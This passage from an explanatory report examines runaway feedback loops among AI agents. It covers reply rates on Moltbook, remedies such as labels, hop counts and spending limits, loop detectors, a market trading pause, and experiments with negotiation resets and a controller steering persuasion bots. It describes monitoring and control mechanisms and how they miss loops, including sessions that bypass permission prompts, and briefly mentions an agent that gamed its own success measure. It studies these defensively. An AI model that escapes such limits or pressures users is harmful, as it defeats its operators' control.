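The loop gain, meaning the average number of replies per comment, can also be estimated from these studies. Each reply to a comment answers exactly one comment, so the gain equals the share of comments that are such replies. It is about 0.07 in Holtz's and Ayan's data and 0.13 in Eziz's. The gain falls with depth. In Eziz's data, a post with any comments got an average of 5.57 direct comments, each direct comment got an average of 0.153 replies, and each of those replies got 0.008.

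Busy threads have more replies to comments, but they don't keep getting deeper. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that only 13.2% of posts with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments. The median thread reached depth 3, and few went beyond 7. As threads grew, more agents commented directly on the post.

The chain of 47 is an exception. If every comment drew an average of 0.13 replies, a chain that long would be practically impossible, even among the roughly 519,000 commented threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected. A few agents must have been far more persistent than the rest, or one agent kept replying to itself. Ayan's larger collection has no chain deeper than 7, perhaps because Moltbook returns only about 100 comments per request. Zerhoudi and colleagues re-collected 7,243 busy posts to recover their full threads. Other studies may have missed long chains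 on such posts, so the averages are more reliable than the maximums.

### Why agents seldom reply there

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute much of this to the checklist. They argue that agents follow the steps it lists and ignore general advice elsewhere in Moltbook's files. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented, which fits a checklist that didn't mention replies.

Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to make replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority. The share of threads in which the author took part hardly changed, from 13.1% to 12.7%. So far, this doesn't support the idea that a missing step kept authors away from their own threads, though the data cover only four days after the researchers' cutoff and some agents may not have adopted the new routine yet.

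Another part of the same rewrite seems to have worked. The new checklist included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%. If this instruction caused the drop, the operators of a platform can slow down thousands of agents with different owners by editing one file, and could also speed them all up by mistake.

The effect of more frequent heartbeats is harder to judge. After the interval fell to 30 minutes, the share of posts with any comment dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues think agents posted more than others could comment on. But Ayan found that 96% of the posts on the busiest day, February 9, were short commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Few agents comment on such posts, so a large number of them would lower the share even if agents discussed everything else as much as before. Token posts can't explain why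 the threads are so shallow, however, because about 84% of the comments were on other posts.

### Repetition without a partner

Agents on Moltbook rarely answer each other for long, but they often repeat themselves. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact duplicates. The paper attributes 16.1% of all messages to seven templates, several of them advertisements for cryptocurrencies. But the counts it lists for them total only 9,639, or about 7.5% of the 128,906 posts and comments.

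One short phrase appeared about 81,000 times in Holtz's data. The number of messages containing it may be much smaller, because a single message can repeat a phrase thousands of times. Holtz couldn't determine whether the repetition was deliberate spam or came from models that got stuck while writing. In either case, a model can repeat a phrase within one message without any other agent replying.

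Much of the later repetition also came from a few accounts. In Ayan's data, 0.16% of posts held 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 58,747 threads, about 11% of those with comments, in which one agent other than the original poster wrote at least five comments and more than half of the total. These agents may have been returning to the same post on a schedule. A filter for duplicate messages would catch many of them but would be a poor way to count feedback loops.

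A long thread also doesn't prove that agents kept it going by themselves. Ayan notes that Moltbook doesn't verify whether an account acts autonomously, follows a person's instructions or has a person typing its messages. To an outside observer, a chain of 47 replies could be a loop or an exchange like the one that led Flux's owner to shut it down.

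## How loops are detected and stopped

Some remedies lower the loop gain, so that exchanges die out by themselves. Others cap the total number of actions whatever the gain is. The rest break a cycle that is already running, so someone or something has to detect it first. Remedies also differ in whose cooperation they need:

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Label on automatic messages | Gain | Sender and receiver |
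| Memory of whom an agent has answered | Gain | One agent in each pair |
| Permitted silent reply | Gain | The model and its harness |
| Hop count carried with the message | Length of each chain | Every agent in the chain |
| Limit on turns, time or spending | Total actions of one run | The owner of that run |
| Pause | Conditions when the exchange resumes | Whoever runs the shared system |
| Reset | What a stuck agent reads next | The agent's owner |
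| Call to a person | Who decides the next step | The person |

### Fewer replies per message

A remedy that lowers the gain doesn't have to work every time. If each automatic message triggers an average of 1.2 others, traffic grows. If the agents leave 30% of those replies unsent, the gain falls to 0.84 and an exchange ends after about six messages on average.

Labels can fail badly, however, if even one program ignores them. Suppose ten responders on a mailing list answer every message from anyone else and write to the whole list. Nine of them mark their replies as automatic and leave marked messages unanswered, as Moore's standard recommends. The tenth does neither. After a person posts one message, the responders send 10, 18, 90, 162 and 810 replies in the first five rounds, because the tenth answers every marked reply and each of its unmarked answers draws nine more. If the tenth either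 marked its own replies or left marked messages unanswered, the exchange would stop after 19 replies.

LLM agents also need a way to stay silent. OpenClaw suppresses the reply HEARTBEAT_OK, so a model can answer its harness without messaging anyone. According to OpenClaw's *Session Tools*, after one agent contacts another, the two can alternate for up to five turns, and the contacted agent can stop earlier by replying REPLY_SKIP. A copy of the documentation in the openskynet project adds ANNOUNCE_SKIP, which keeps the agent from posting a closing message to its chat channel. The chat models that wrote "[No response]" had no such option. OpenClaw still relies on the model to write the exact phrase, so the five-turn limit remains useful.

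Claude Code lets a user's separate sessions send each other messages. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness labels these messages for the receiving model as coming from another session, not the user. The label limits what a message can authorize, but it doesn't forbid a reply. An idle session starts a new turn when a message arrives, so two sessions could keep triggering each other. Some messages between machines carry no reply address, which prevents a direct reply, much as an empty return address does in email. A session can also ask for one notice when another becomes idle, instead of checking repeatedly. The request lasts up to 12 hours.

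Email has a standard label that any mail program can recognize, while OpenClaw and Claude Code each use their own markers. ClawHub's *A2A Chatting*, an add-on for OpenClaw agents, puts "[DO NOT REPLY]" in the text of notifications. A model in another harness might obey those words, but it could also ignore them, as it could any other text. The add-on's message format includes the sender's name and identifier, and a session to reply to if the sender wants an answer, but it has no field for the number of automatic messages that led to the current one.

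### Limits on the whole exchange

Such a field could work like the hop count in email if each reply carried it forward. If two agents raised the count by one in every reply and stopped at 20, their exchange would end even if neither kept any history. As in email, the count would limit the length of each chain but not the number of chains.

A budget that agents divide among their replies would also cap the total number of messages. If a message with a budget of 100 got three replies, one unit would count for the message itself and each reply would get 33 of the remaining 99. The exchange could never exceed 100 messages, no matter how it branched. But every agent would have to pass on the correct budget, and an agent that gave each reply a new budget of 100 would remove the cap.

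Within a single program, the developer controls all the counts but can still misjudge how they combine. Suppose a coordinator may delegate a task three times. Each delegation allows five tries, and each try allows 20 turns with one model call per turn. The program can make

3 × 5 × 20 = 300 calls,

although none of its settings is higher than 20. If the five tries are retries after an initial attempt, the total is 360.

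If a scheduler restarts the coordinator every half hour until it delivers a result, with no limit on restarts, the program can make 14,400 calls a day indefinitely, even though every inner limit works as intended. Hou and colleagues looked for this gap in bound coverage in public code. A single counter for all levels keeps the limits from multiplying. If every call subtracts one from a shared allowance of 100, the run ends after 100 calls, as long as the scheduler doesn't refill the allowance.

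A spending limit accounts for some things that a turn limit misses, such as the growing cost of rereading a long history. Anthropic's documentation for its agent software calls a budget a good default for agents in production. Without limits, the agent runs until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase".

But spending limits stop loops late. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that a conversation going in circles can use up the budget of fifty good ones before a token limit stops it. It recommends a limit of three or five handoffs per conversation, depending on how the agents are connected. With a limit of three, the billing and technical agents that kept passing a refund request back and forth would have to stop before the fourth handoff.

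Tight limits also cut off useful work. If a task has a 10% chance of finishing at each turn, a limit of 20 turns stops about 12% of runs that would have finished later. Raising the limit to 50 reduces this to 0.5%, but every stuck run then runs for 50 turns instead of 20. Stopping a run does less harm if its work is saved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent that can't finish report its partial results, explain the problem and save its state so that the task can resume. But if a program automatically resumes the task with a new allowance each time, a stuck task can run indefinitely.

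### Telling a loop from useful repetition

Repeated wording is the easiest sign of a loop to check for, but small changes can hide it. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a model's output that repeated the same phrase on every line while the line number and a label changed. A detector that required exact repetition missed the loop, but a check for repeated phrases caught it. Neither would catch two agents that thank each other in new words every time.

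A harness can instead compare the state that the agents share, such as files, open tickets or a list of unfinished tasks. After each round, it computes a hash of that state and checks whether it matches an earlier one, the same method used to find reverts on Wikipedia. This detects the livelock between the critic and the executor, in which the same two versions of the report keep returning. If the executor words each version differently, the harness can record which of the critic's two rules the report meets, and that record will still repeat.

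This approach suits livelocks because each step can look normal. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent* (2026), the monthly bill may be the only symptom.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to single agents. It counts a tool call as part of a loop only if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. A repeated call can return new information, for example when an agent checks again whether a job has finished. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 29.9% of repeated calls did, and a detector that ignored results would have wrongly counted those calls as loops.

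Detectors in use differ in what they count as a loop. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) fingerprints each tool call together with its arguments. When the same fingerprint appears a third time, the harness adds a warning to the conversation and also skips the agent's tool calls for that turn, because a model can ignore a warning. This rule doesn't take results into account, so it can also interrupt an agent that is waiting for a slow job. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, requires four identical calls in a row with identical results, according to Chen and colleagues. That makes false alarms rarer, but an agent that alternates between two calls never triggers the rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a detector that compares all actions within a window of recent steps, which catches the alternation but misses any cycle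 longer than the window.

Comparing states can also miss loops and raise false alarms. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other about once every three weeks, so a detector would have had to keep its records for months. The price of the fly book never repeated while it was rising, so a detector would have found no matching state. Matching states can also be harmless, as most reverts between Wikipedia bots were. An unchanged state doesn't prove that an agent is stuck, since the agent may have to read 30 files before it changes one.

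Detecting a loop doesn't get the agent out of it. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate barely changed. They then trained the model on its own loops, using each repeated call as a bad example and the first later action that broke the loop as a good one. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to 4.67. Success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so the main gain was in fewer steps. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

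A harness can cause loops by the way it shortens the history. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarized older steps. To test why, Chen and colleagues copied 300 of these shortened histories and removed the record of the latest call from each copy. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and in 3.3% with it.

*A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* found that using summaries as a repair had the opposite effect, reducing loop rates from 26.7% to 24.5% in one model and from 13.7% to 9.6% in another. Both results make sense if a summary can remove repetitive text that leads to more repetition, but can also remove the record that would have prevented it.

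### Five seconds without trading

The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, is the best-known case of a pause that came just before a recovery. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the report, a mutual fund company had started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 stock index. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

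High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, absorbed some of these contracts at first, then began passing them among themselves. In about 15 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Much of the volume came from the same positions changing hands, so it was not the sign it would normally be that the market could absorb a large sale. Because the selling program's target was nine percent of volume, these trades alone allowed it to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

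At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, as CME's Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

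During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices stabilized and soon began to rise.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, but one event isn't enough to establish what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the link between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before. These traders' programs apparently didn't malfunction, so the pause probably helped by changing the conditions they reacted to. Just before the pause, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Five seconds gave buyers time to add more. A pause wouldn't stop the loop between Ana's and Ben's vacation responders, because the next note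 would still be waiting when it ended.

The pause also covered only one market. Some stocks and funds kept falling while the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. CME Group (2010) afterward urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. The uneven recovery supports that request, although CME had an interest in presenting its own safeguard as a success.

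### A fixed message for a stuck negotiation

A reset changes what an agent reads before it continues. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) combined a reset with a message written in advance. Their agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to arrange a sales meeting with a simulated executive at a cryptocurrency fund. Claude Haiku 4.5 worded the executive's replies, but a conventional program decided whether to grant the meeting by searching the agents' messages for certain phrases.

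By the third message, the executive demanded that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their instructions prohibited. All 15 runs of this scenario reached that deadlock, and a program detected it. The outcome then depended on what the program did next:

| Condition | What the executive received | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Nothing more, because the run ended | 0 of 5 |
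| Fixed message | A prepared text of 394 characters | 5 of 5 |
| Model-written message | The same prepared text, because the model's texts failed a check | 5 of 5 |

In both recovery conditions, the program first cut the agents' history from several thousand characters to 76. The executive's memory stayed intact.

Nakatsu and Wang conclude that this kind of recovery works where steering by models alone does not. Their comparison doesn't show this, because the runs without recovery ended as soon as the program detected the deadlock, before the agents could send another message. The fixed message succeeded because Nakatsu and Wang had written it to contain every phrase the executive's program required, and they acknowledge that the test had a known solution. The shortened history can't explain the success, since the message would have been the same with the full history.

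The experiment also didn't show whether a message written by the model would have worked, because all five of the model's texts failed the check and never reached the executive. The check accepted fewer phrases than the executive did, and the prompt left out one of the requirements that the prepared text met. The harness didn't save the rejected texts, so nobody can try them now. The same model, acting as a reviewer in a separate call, had approved four of the five texts that the code check rejected.

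In a simpler scenario without the deadlock, 12 of 15 runs became polite loops in which the agents kept making unacceptable offers in new words. A loop detector ended each of these after four turns and at most 33 model calls. The other three runs succeeded with their first message. No run recovered after a failed first attempt, so stopping early probably prevented few successes.

A fixed message can also end an exchange, for example by stating that the agent will not reply again and naming a person to contact. Writing one does not require knowing the other side's conditions or the phrases that would persuade it, and a real negotiator rarely knows those phrases.

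### A controller for stalled conversations

In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) tried to correct conversations at every turn instead of waiting for a deadlock. In their simulation, an agent on a financial website tried to persuade a visitor to contact an advisor. Language models played both roles. After each turn, the visitor scored its own resistance, and a feedback controller compared the score with a target.

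The controller was of a common type called PID, which is also used in cruise control. It adds three terms, based on the current gap, the sum of all gaps so far, and the change since the previous turn:

u = Kₚ × gap + Kᵢ × sum of gaps + K_d × change in gap

Liss and colleagues give an example with a target of 0.15 and resistance scores of 0.55, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49. The latest gap (target minus score) is −0.34, the gaps add up to −1.46, and the last change in the gap is 0.01. Weighting these three numbers by 1, 0.2 and 0.5 gives an output of −0.34 − 0.292 + 0.005, or about −0.63. Almost half of that comes from the accumulated gaps, so the correction grows if a conversation stays stuck.

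Another component chose among four sales approaches. A stall rule switched approaches or ended the conversation if resistance hadn't moved for three turns. In 60,425 simulated visits, 78.1% of visitors agreed to contact an advisor under the full system, compared with 46.1% when the website's agent had only a system prompt. To count as a success, a visitor also had to finish with a resistance score below 0.40.

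That requirement makes the result hard to interpret because the controller restricted which scores the visitor could report, and so influenced one of the measures of its own success. The published formulas also seem to reinforce trends instead of correcting them. When resistance is falling, the visitor can report only the same score or a lower one, and when it is rising or has stalled, only the same score or a higher one.

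Liss and colleagues didn't report a test of the full system without the controller, so the controller's contribution is unknown. They attribute 97% of the variation between the factors they compared to which version of the component chose the sales approach. Two types of visitor almost never agreed under the simple prompt but agreed more than 60% of the time under the full system. Among bereaved visitors, however, the agreement rate fell from 90.1% to 65.6%, apparently because a persuasion strategy replaced the sympathetic answers that had worked.

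The stall rule can't distinguish a stalled conversation from one that is getting worse. In one published conversation, the visitor's resistance more than tripled, rising from 0.18 to 0.41, 0.59 and then 0.62. The system ended the conversation as a dead end because each change was below 0.3. Ending it may still have been sensible.

### Who can step in

A person can resolve conflicts that no counter or controller can, such as one over which of three programming languages a company wants. A system that relies on a person also needs a rule for when nobody answers. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code holds a message for approval in an open terminal, it drops the message after five minutes without an answer. A loop therefore can't continue just because the user is away.

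By default, however, Claude Code asks the user to approve a message only when exactly one of the two sessions bypasses permission prompts. Two ordinary sessions, or two that both bypass the prompts, can exchange messages without approval. The rule protects permissions and wasn't designed to catch loops. Asking about every message would catch them, but the user would also have to approve every useful message.

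When agents have different owners, each owner can limit only their own. That is enough to stop a two-party exchange, but in a larger group the remaining agents can keep answering each other. Wikipedia can require approval for bots and block their accounts because they all edit on the same site, but no operator has that power over an exchange that crosses platforms. If Ana's agent answers Discord messages by email and Ben's agent answers email on Discord, each platform records messages in only one direction, so its records show no replies.
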